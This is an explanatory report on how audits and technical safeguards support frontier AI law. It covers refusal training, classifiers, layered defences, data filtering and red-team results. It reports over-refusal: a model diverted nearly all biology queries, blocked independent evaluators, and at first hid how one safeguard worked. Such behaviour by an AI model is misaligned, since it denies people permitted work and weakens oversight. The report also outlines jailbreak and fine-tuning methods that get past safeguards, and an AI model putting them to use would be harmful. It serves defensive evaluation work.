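# Third-party audits and technical safeguards alongside AI regulation, and why they may not be enough alone

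## What do audits and technical safeguards add to AI law?

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks an AI developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. A technical safeguard is a measure in or around an AI system that makes harmful behaviour or use less likely, such as a filter on users' requests, training that teaches a model to refuse, or monitoring of suspicious accounts. Laws increasingly depend on both, especially for frontier models, which are those near the leading edge of capability. US state laws define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

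California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, lets frontier developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it. They disclose much of it in a frontier AI framework, a written account of how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to choose the precautions and keeps the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois followed with their own frontier laws, which are the subject of *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI. The news service MLex (2026) reported in September that California's governor had approved two more bills, on third-party audits and independent assessments.

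### Duty, safeguard, audit, enforcement

Suppose a law requires developers to take reasonable care that their models do not help anyone carry out cyberattacks. This example is invented, but developers' safety frameworks typically do cover large-scale cyberattacks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

Engineers have to turn the legal duty into safeguards, because the duty alone doesn't stop anyone from misusing a model. They train the model to refuse requests for ransomware, use a second model to screen users' prompts before they reach it, and watch for accounts that keep probing for weaknesses. An auditor then checks whether the screen is running on every product and catches what the company says it catches. If the auditor finds that the company switched the screen off for its business customers, an enforcer,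 perhaps a state attorney general, can order a fix or seek a penalty.

Without a legal duty, a company can still build technical safeguards and hire an auditor. But it can also drop the safeguards when paying customers complain, and the auditor can check only against the company's own standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for far more auditing than exists today, but says it needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply. Even when a law exists, it can be too vague to audit well. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms but doesn't spell out how they should deal with particular risks. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, Bogen (2025) expects that gap to make it hard to get platforms to act.

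An auditor can report a missing safeguard but can't supply it. Bogen makes this point about red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A red team's report doesn't prevent harm until someone retrains the model or adds a filter.

Critics of SB 53 complain that it doesn't require audits. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues against copying the law at federal level. ARI grants that the law binds companies to their own commitments but finds no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. In the cyberattack case, a victim might well be the first outsider to learn that the screen had failed. ARI's account seems to conflict with that of Singer and colleagues, in which the state can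 verify companies' claims. Both are probably right, because the power to investigate those claims is different from a routine check that happens even when no one is suspicious.

Companies can ignore an audit's findings if no one enforces them. According to research that Bogen cites, companies often fail to act on bad results from their own internal evaluations. In a talk the same year, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) described the same thing happening with audits and outside research. Someone identifies a problem, and the company finds it interesting but launches anyway. She recommends deciding the consequences of a bad result before anyone runs the test.

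### Why regulators want outside help

The company knows whether its cyberattack screen works, but almost nobody outside it does. Homewood and colleagues point out that even inside the company, board members, senior managers and staff on other projects may have little idea whether their colleagues are following the framework.

Expertise is also scarce. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, or to keep up with new kinds of model. Government institutes in the UK and the US test some models before release, and have found problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do all the auditing that is needed, but they don't want to leave it to the market either. They want private auditors to do the work while public authorities set minimum standards and punish negligent audits.

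The speed of AI development makes regulation hard to time. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may lock in the wrong policy and late ones leave people exposed. Outside assessments can help collect evidence in the meantime, but they also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

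Requiring companies to publish everything would not replace audits, partly because some of the material should stay secret. A full description of the cyberattack screen, for example, would help anyone trying to get past it. Brundage and colleagues add that much of the material needs an expert to interpret it, and that public documents rarely give exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome result.

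An auditor gets around this by reading the private evidence and publishing a conclusion. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, calls this "evidence-laundering" in a post on the forum LessWrong, and says he means nothing bad by it. He uses the term for reports whose conclusions rest on facts they leave out. Readers of such a report have to trust the auditor's judgement as well as the auditor's honesty, which is a lot to ask when the auditor publishes little more than a statement that everything seemed fine.

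Audits may also change behaviour before anyone writes a report. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their bosses. But some employees will censor themselves in front of an outsider, and an audit that mistakenly finds no problems falsely reassures everyone.

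### What the words mean

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" almost interchangeably, and Bogen worries that lawmakers will pass a requirement that sounds rigorous but amounts to a formality. The cyberattack case shows how the three terms differ.

*Verification* means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that the screen was running on every product on 1 March. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example by giving it a set of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. In an *audit*, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can be confident that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. One audit may include several evaluations and a good deal of verification.

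Buck thinks this combines two jobs that need different skills. One is producing new facts, as the nonprofit evaluator METR does when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities. The other is judging whether existing evidence supports a conclusion, as METR did when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. He doubts that one organisation needs to do both, and names *Frontier AI Auditing* among the papers that treat them as one job.

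Under a typical framework, a company first tests whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to give serious help with an attack. If it has, the company tests whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three things outsiders can do at either stage. They can confirm the developer's results, test the model using their own methods, or provide expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The third is barely a check, as the Forum more or less concedes when it describes this role as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialist tests or adding capacity. A statement that outside experts took part therefore may not mean that they checked the developer's safety claims.

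It also matters who the assessor answers to. Bogen reports that a first-party review is a company's assessment of itself, a second-party review comes from someone under contract to the company, and a third-party review comes from someone more independent. She admits that the line between the last two is blurry. Most writing on frontier AI calls any outside assessor a third party, including an accountancy firm that the developer chose and paid. An auditor who conducts a "third-party audit" required by a bill may therefore not be independent of the company.

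Assessors also differ in what they get to see:

- With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs.
- With *white-box access*, an auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings.
- With *outside-the-box access*, an auditor can see documents, logs, training information and staff.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators of frontier models had only the first.

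### Keeping the rules and having good ones

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law or its own framework requires, while an adequacy assessment checks whether the company's measures are good enough to keep risk acceptable. A company can honestly pass a compliance audit and still fail an adequacy assessment.

A company's framework might promise that, before each release, staff will test the cyberattack screen on 500 known malicious requests, and that the screen will block at least 95% of them. The compliance auditor checks the records, finds that staff ran the test on time and that the screen blocked 97%, and signs off. A second assessor then tries a method the framework doesn't mention, splitting an attack into twenty small programming questions that are each harmless on their own. The screen lets all twenty through and the model helps build the attack, even though everything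 in the first audit is still true.

Conversely, a company with an excellent screen might miss its own testing deadline, which would be a compliance failure with little effect on risk.

Audits of compliance are easier to write into law than audits of adequacy, because an auditor can check compliance against a written text. A California Assembly bill, for example, defines a "covered audit" partly as one that verifies whether an AI system or model complies with state law. Judging adequacy requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, and companies disagree about that. Homewood and colleagues note that some define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have already released.

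Even a compliance check can be light or thorough, and either kind would let a company say that an outsider had reviewed its compliance. Homewood and colleagues describe both extremes, using the term "review" for checks against rules the company has set for itself. In the minimal version, one of the big accountancy firms looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't hold back any release until the result is in. In the fullest version, the firm brings in specialists, examines technical systems as well as paperwork, and returns every year. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain releases until it complies in key areas.

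### How broad, and how independent?

Bogen's survey offers a way to tell such exercises apart by placing each one on two scales.

Assessments differ first in breadth. In an *exploratory* assessment, testers probe the model without a fixed list of harms. A *structured* one works through a set list, with cyberattacks as one entry among many. A *focused* one studies a single harm in depth, which for cyberattacks would include attackers' behavior and weak points outside the model as well as the model's skills. A *specific* one measures something exact, such as the share of malicious requests that the screen blocks. Narrow results are easier to compare and to attach penalties to, but they miss whatever nobody thought to measure, and a company can tune its system to the metric. Broad exploration can find unexpected problems, but the company can more easily dismiss them as anecdotal.

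The second scale is independence. Bogen judges it by how much control the company has over the questions and the publication of the answers, and by whether the assessor hopes for more work from the company. Greater independence tends to make an assessment more credible but limit the assessor's access. Insiders can see an unreleased model and talk to the people who built it. A journalist owes the company nothing, but usually has to wait for the release and work from the public product.

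The table uses Bogen's scales. The placings of the European audits and the framework audits apply her definitions; the rest follow her own discussion.

| Assessment | Breadth | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own red-teaming before release | Exploratory | Low | The company decides what to do with the results |
| Pre-release tests by a US government institute, by agreement with the developer | Varies | Moderate | The terms of the agreements are confidential |
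| Compliance audit of a frontier AI framework, at the developer's request | Focused or specific | Moderate | The framework itself may be poor |
| Yearly audits of large platforms under the Digital Services Act | Structured | Moderate | Few concrete expectations to audit against |
| Bias audits of hiring software in New York City | Specific | Moderate to high | One metric, which can miss new forms of discrimination |
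| Reviewer of Meta's housing advertisements under a legal settlement | Specific | High | Covers only the metrics in the settlement |
| Investigations by journalists and academics | Any | High | Little inside access, and usually after release |

No row is best at everything, and current proposals are spread widely across the scheme. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for all of them, and cautions that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Some proposals call for audits of particular uses of AI. Others would create independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government would license or recognise to assess developers. Others favour a single testing body, government approval before release, or embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors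 working inside a company with access close to an employee's. CDT's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly built system could overlook the most serious risks, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

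## How do technical safeguards work, and how well do they hold?

Most frontier models run on their developers' servers, and users reach them through a website or a programming interface. Hosting gives a developer several chances to stop misuse, from before the model exists until after a user has read an answer. The prompt screen in the cyberattack example used one of these chances. Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download give up most of them.

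### The layers of a hosted model

A developer can start by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classes this as "capability limitation" because the aim is a model that lacks the knowledge, however cleverly someone asks. Filtering adds no computation per request after training, but a model trained without any virology can't help virologists with legitimate work either. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, describes early evidence that filtering can remove harmful abilities and spare benign ones. It's still unclear how precisely developers can target the harmful ones.

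In refusal training, the next safeguard, engineers give the model examples of harmful requests and reward it for declining them. This adds almost nothing to running costs, because the model does the refusing itself, and it works well when people ask plainly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model. In tests with prompts in seven languages, Mythos 5, running without any outer safeguards, responded harmlessly to 97% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.03% of benign ones.

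Those figures don't carry over to specialised work. Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, wrongly refused 0.35% of benign prompts in the same tests. When *BioFirewall* (2026) tested it on screening biological sequences for hazards, it refused to engage with about 7% of the benign sequences and 76% of the toxins. Another Claude model, Sonnet 5, refused 38% of the benign ones.

Refusal training also holds up badly against *jailbreaks*, which are prompting methods that get round a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model protected only by refusal training refused just 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts.

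Developers add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that read the model's prompts and answers and block the harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built theirs from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example prompts and answers for each entry. The researchers then use software to translate the examples, reword them and wrap them in known jailbreak techniques, and they train one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The answer classifier scores the text after every token (a word or part of one), so it can stop the model mid-sentence. To cover a new danger, the developer rewrites the constitution and retrains the classifiers. The classifiers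 run on every request, which added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and they refused an extra 0.38% of real users' traffic.

A patient attacker can spread a project over many conversations so that a classifier flags none of them. Developers therefore also review account activity afterwards for patterns of misuse and ban the people responsible. Account checks can also loosen safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, security and life-science teams can apply for verification and get adjusted safeguards. The main drawback of monitoring is reduced privacy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that anyone who uses Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the answers for 30 days, and that some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions for that reason.

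In a staged release, the developer controls who gets the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to a limited set of partners who use it to defend software. A small group of known users probably contains few attackers, and the defenders get time to fix weaknesses before others can use the model to find them. Everyone outside the group has to wait, including security teams with legitimate uses for it.

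All of this assumes that the model stays on the developer's servers. Anyone who copies its weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run it without classifiers or account checks. The UK AI Security Institute has found that basic techniques cheaply remove refusal training from open-weight models, and there's no reason they would work less well on stolen ones. Only the filtering of the training data would still hinder a thief. Developers can limit which staff and machines have access to the weights, and watch for large transfers out of the network. These measures don't cause any user's request to be refused, but they cost money and slow down the company's own researchers.

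### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same share as with a single layer.

Real systems are probably somewhere in between. To find out where, an assessor needs to know how each layer does on the attacks that have already beaten the layers before it:

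share getting through = (missed by layer 1) × (of those, missed by layer 2) × (of those, missed by layer 3)

If the first layer misses 10% of attacks, the second misses half of those, and the third misses 80% of what is left, then 4% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8). That is forty times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently. Each layer could still miss only 10% of all attacks when tested alone, so testing the layers separately would not reveal the problem.

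Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Researchers can measure whether the holes line up. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to the 2025 paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information. Two classifiers of the same type, one about a third the size of the other, tended to give similar scores. A *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity, agreed with the larger classifier less often, and combining those two stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. So a developer gains more by adding a different kind of detector than by adding another of the same kind, although these detectors all learned from much the same data and may share some blind spots.

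The rates at which layers wrongly refuse requests add up rather than multiply. If each of the three layers wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, and no two block the same ones, together they block 0.3%.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Account monitoring helps by limiting the number of attempts per account. If the developer bans an account after 20 attempts, that account's chance of success is only about 2%, and an attacker who wants 1,000 attempts needs 50 accounts.

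Real attempts aren't independent, though. People learn from the ones that fail, and someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse it or post it online. After that, each attempt's chance of success may be close to 100% until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

### Anthropic's classifiers under attack

To test a prototype of their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break it. They offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that works on the great majority of harmful requests in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though some extracted harmful information.

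One report at first seemed to describe a successful attack on the answer classifier, but the classifier had flagged the harmful text. A fault in the surrounding software then let up to 128 more tokens through. An auditor who tested only the classifier would have missed the fault.

The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. The figures given above, 23.7% more computing and 0.38% more refusals, are for an improved version, which the researchers tested with automated evaluations. It refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. The 2025 paper therefore didn't show that a single system could both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and rarely refuse ordinary users' requests.

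Cunningham and colleagues tried to get both. They began by finding holes in the earlier design. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in coded language that meant little to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that lower performance less.

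The researchers' main repair was a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It had fewer serious failures per attempt, but needed 50% more computation than the previous pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they put a linear probe in front of it that reuses numbers the main model computes while writing. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd word wouldn't set it off. In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. A weighted average of their two scores then determines whether to block.

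The classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attack succeeds if either stage misses it. If the probe missed 2% of attacks and the classifier missed 10% of the rest, nearly 12% would get through. If both stages instead checked every exchange and either could block it, only 0.2% would get through, assuming their misses were independent. Developers can reduce the problem by setting the probe to flag exchanges on slight suspicion, which is practical because flagged exchanges go to the classifier rather than being refused outright.

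Anthropic ran the finished system silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it needed 3.5% of the computing of the previous generation of classifiers. Red-teamers then spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, and none that worked on all eight.

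These results are strong, but some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, yet in their own side-by-side comparison the previous generation already refused only 0.073%. The counts of serious failures are also small (13 for the previous generation, one for the final system), so the exact ratios don't mean much. More worryingly, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme later found one, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty programme may therefore not attract the best attackers.

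### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its trends report, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work and more than 30 frontier systems. Because its testers always got through, the institute compares safeguards by how long that took.

In one pair of tests, experts attacked the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. They got past the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but the newer model's took over 7 hours and required them to invent a technique. The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for known vulnerabilities.

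But biology is one of the most heavily defended areas. Xander Davies of the institute reported in a talk that breaking the safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (*State of Jailbreaks*, 2025). Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. More capable models weren't reliably safer either, since differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack. The institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it, and where. An auditor therefore can't use a good result on biology to judge how well the same model is protected against misuse for hacking.

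Hours of expert work measure the effort needed to develop an attack, not the risk to the public. A beginner would presumably need far longer than 7 hours to invent the technique, but only minutes to copy it from a forum. And an answer that breaks the company's rules may still be wrong or useless. The institute makes a modest case for safeguards, arguing that strong ones on the most capable models delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. It calls that delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare.

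### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival, and work on building frontier AI. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8 at launch, usually answers instead. Later versions, including Fable 5.2, also run classifiers on every request, and Anthropic blocks some requests without a substitute answer, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

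Sending people to a weaker model makes a false alarm less annoying than a flat refusal, so Anthropic made its safeguards very cautious. At launch, it said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The weapons classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of requests. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the 5% is only an upper limit, but covering whole subjects presumably catches more harmless people than covering weapons alone.

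Fable 5's safeguards restricted biologists the most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries diverted to a weaker model, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85%. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained of little use for professional drug research.

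The safeguards also hindered outside scrutiny. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic at first hid from users how its safeguard on frontier AI development worked. After complaints, it made the safeguard visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

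For hacking, Fable 5 uses the same two-stage design as the weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* gives the results of several attempts to break it:

| Who attacked | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of simple hacking tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, perhaps 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each good for one task |
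| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack | Exploited a weakness in the Firefox browser, but found no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one |

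The institute made progress in a few hours, while the public bounty produced almost nothing in about a thousand hours. Skill explains some of the difference, but the bounty participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface, or rewind a conversation after a block as a real attacker might. The institute warned against comparing its times with those from its other tests, because it had to adapt its methods quickly to long hacking tasks. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

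Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that the technique gave attackers little they didn't already have. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

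### How an assessor judges a safeguard

Whether the Amazon technique showed a serious failure depends on what the safeguard was supposed to do. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to define this first. Under its five-step method, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute also wants developers to share their reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

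A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks puts the duty on the user, so it isn't yet a requirement for a safeguard. The institute would rewrite it to say that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. Even that wording doesn't define what counts as helping with an attack. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block and allow. They should block ransomware and the development of exploits, and allow debugging and the fixing of known flaws. They should also stop the model from finding vulnerabilities, but only those that other widely available models can't find.

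By that standard, the Amazon technique was minor. But at launch, Anthropic's *System Card* had described the blocks as covering potentially harmful offensive uses, including those that could also serve defence. Under that broader description, the episode looks more like a failure of the blocks. An assessor should ask for the detailed requirement in writing before the tests start, because a company that writes it afterwards can word it to exclude whatever went wrong.

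The requirement also needs a threat model, which is an account of who might attack and with what skill, time and money. Anthropic expected its hacking safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This claim is testable, but the UK institute's results don't quite settle it, because the answer depends on what counts as breaking the safeguards. Its testers got answers to single questions within hours, but after more than two days they still couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long attack.

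The institute accepts red-teaming, automated attacks and tests on fixed sets of prompts as evidence, and it recommends that outsiders either produce or check it. In the cyberattack example, the company's screen blocked 97% of 500 known malicious requests. An assessor would accept that as evidence about familiar attacks, then ask for people to try new ones and for details of how long they had and what tools they could use. The assessor would also ask how many harmless requests the screen blocked, because a screen that blocked everything would score 100% on the malicious requests.

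*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends publishing those false alarms alongside the results of attacks. It also recommends separate results for each major way of deploying a model, because a company may protect the same model differently on different platforms. It finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. Current evaluations concentrate on the model and mostly leave out the account checks and post-release monitoring that limit repeated attempts. The UK institute's principles do cover measures that keep attackers off the system, but they exclude security against theft of the model's weights, which needs a separate assessment.

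Finally, the developer needs a plan for when the safeguard fails, including a way to judge how bad a failure is. People disagree about this. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores zero, regardless of the other factors. Its score can therefore change even if the model doesn't. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model discover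 the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, now that every scanner detects the flaw.

A scale like this would help a developer decide which weaknesses to fix first, but the developer would have an interest in low scores if it did the scoring itself. The plan should also cover what happens to users during a fix. After the Amazon report, Anthropic had a new classifier ready in under three weeks, and Fable 5 was offline for nearly all of that time.

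## Which harms can a developer's safeguards not reach?

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in June because it had never released the model's weights. No developer can do that with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People who already have a copy can keep using it, even if the developer later finds something wrong with it.

As with stolen weights, the user can leave out the classifiers and account checks, and can remove the refusal training by *fine-tuning*, which means retraining the model on new examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier attempts to make models tamper-resistant within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. The remaining safeguard is filtering the training data, which the paper tests.

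### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

The researchers trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For the strictest version, they listed terms from papers on biology relevant to weapons and removed every document containing two or more of them. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In a less strict version, a classifier kept some of the harmless documents in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

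The researchers then gave the models a fairly harmless public multiple-choice quiz on weapons-related biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that hid the options, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general ability.

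Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on relevant scientific papers, as an attacker might. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

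The filter fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the text could read it without a model. That is reassuring for simple look-ups, but probably less so for a plan that draws on fifty papers.

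Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. Models trained after toxic text was filtered out of their data were not consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency can emerge without any particular fact. Hacking knowledge may be hard to filter out for a different reason, which is that much of it is ordinary programming and networking that a developer can't remove without ruining the model for programmers.

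In absolute terms, 305 million tokens isn't much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already has suitable text could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter with less than $100 of computing. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and quizzes they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make.

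Attackers might not face that obstacle with specialised biological models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, much as chatbots are trained on text, and left out viral proteins. The larger models became noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and stayed about as good on other proteins. But fine-tuning even the largest model on the missing sequences, which come from a public database, restored the lost performance for about $80.

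There is also some doubt about how much of the original result was due to the filter. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that preprocessing that takes little compute can eliminate the filter's advantage in short fine-tuning runs of about 300 steps.

Other researchers have tried to keep more dangerous knowledge out of models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, because models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters,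 predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents filtered instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

A model that knows very little can still learn fast, though. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text it took to bring filtered models up to the level of an unfiltered one at predicting such text. At about a billion parameters, document filtering held out for 0.10 million tokens and token filtering for 0.23 million. Their own method held out for 2.09 million. It filters the data and also, every 50 training steps, pushes the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. (None of these figures is comparable with the 305 million above, which comes from a larger model and a different test.)

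The twentyfold gain is less impressive than it sounds, because one modern AI chip could process 2.09 million tokens through that model in under a minute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The trend is more hopeful. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, which was still tiny by current standards.

### Attackers use what is cheap

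Attackers can avoid the best safeguards by using a less protected model, if it is good enough for their purposes. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using automated hacking frameworks, originally built for red-teaming, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

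Open models and resold access get around different safeguards. An attacker who uses an open model escapes the developer's control altogether. With resold access, requests still go to the developer's servers, so the classifiers can block them. But the developer sees the reseller's account, which makes it harder to verify the real user or ban them permanently.

Some open models can be misused with little or no tampering. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploit development or offensive operations.

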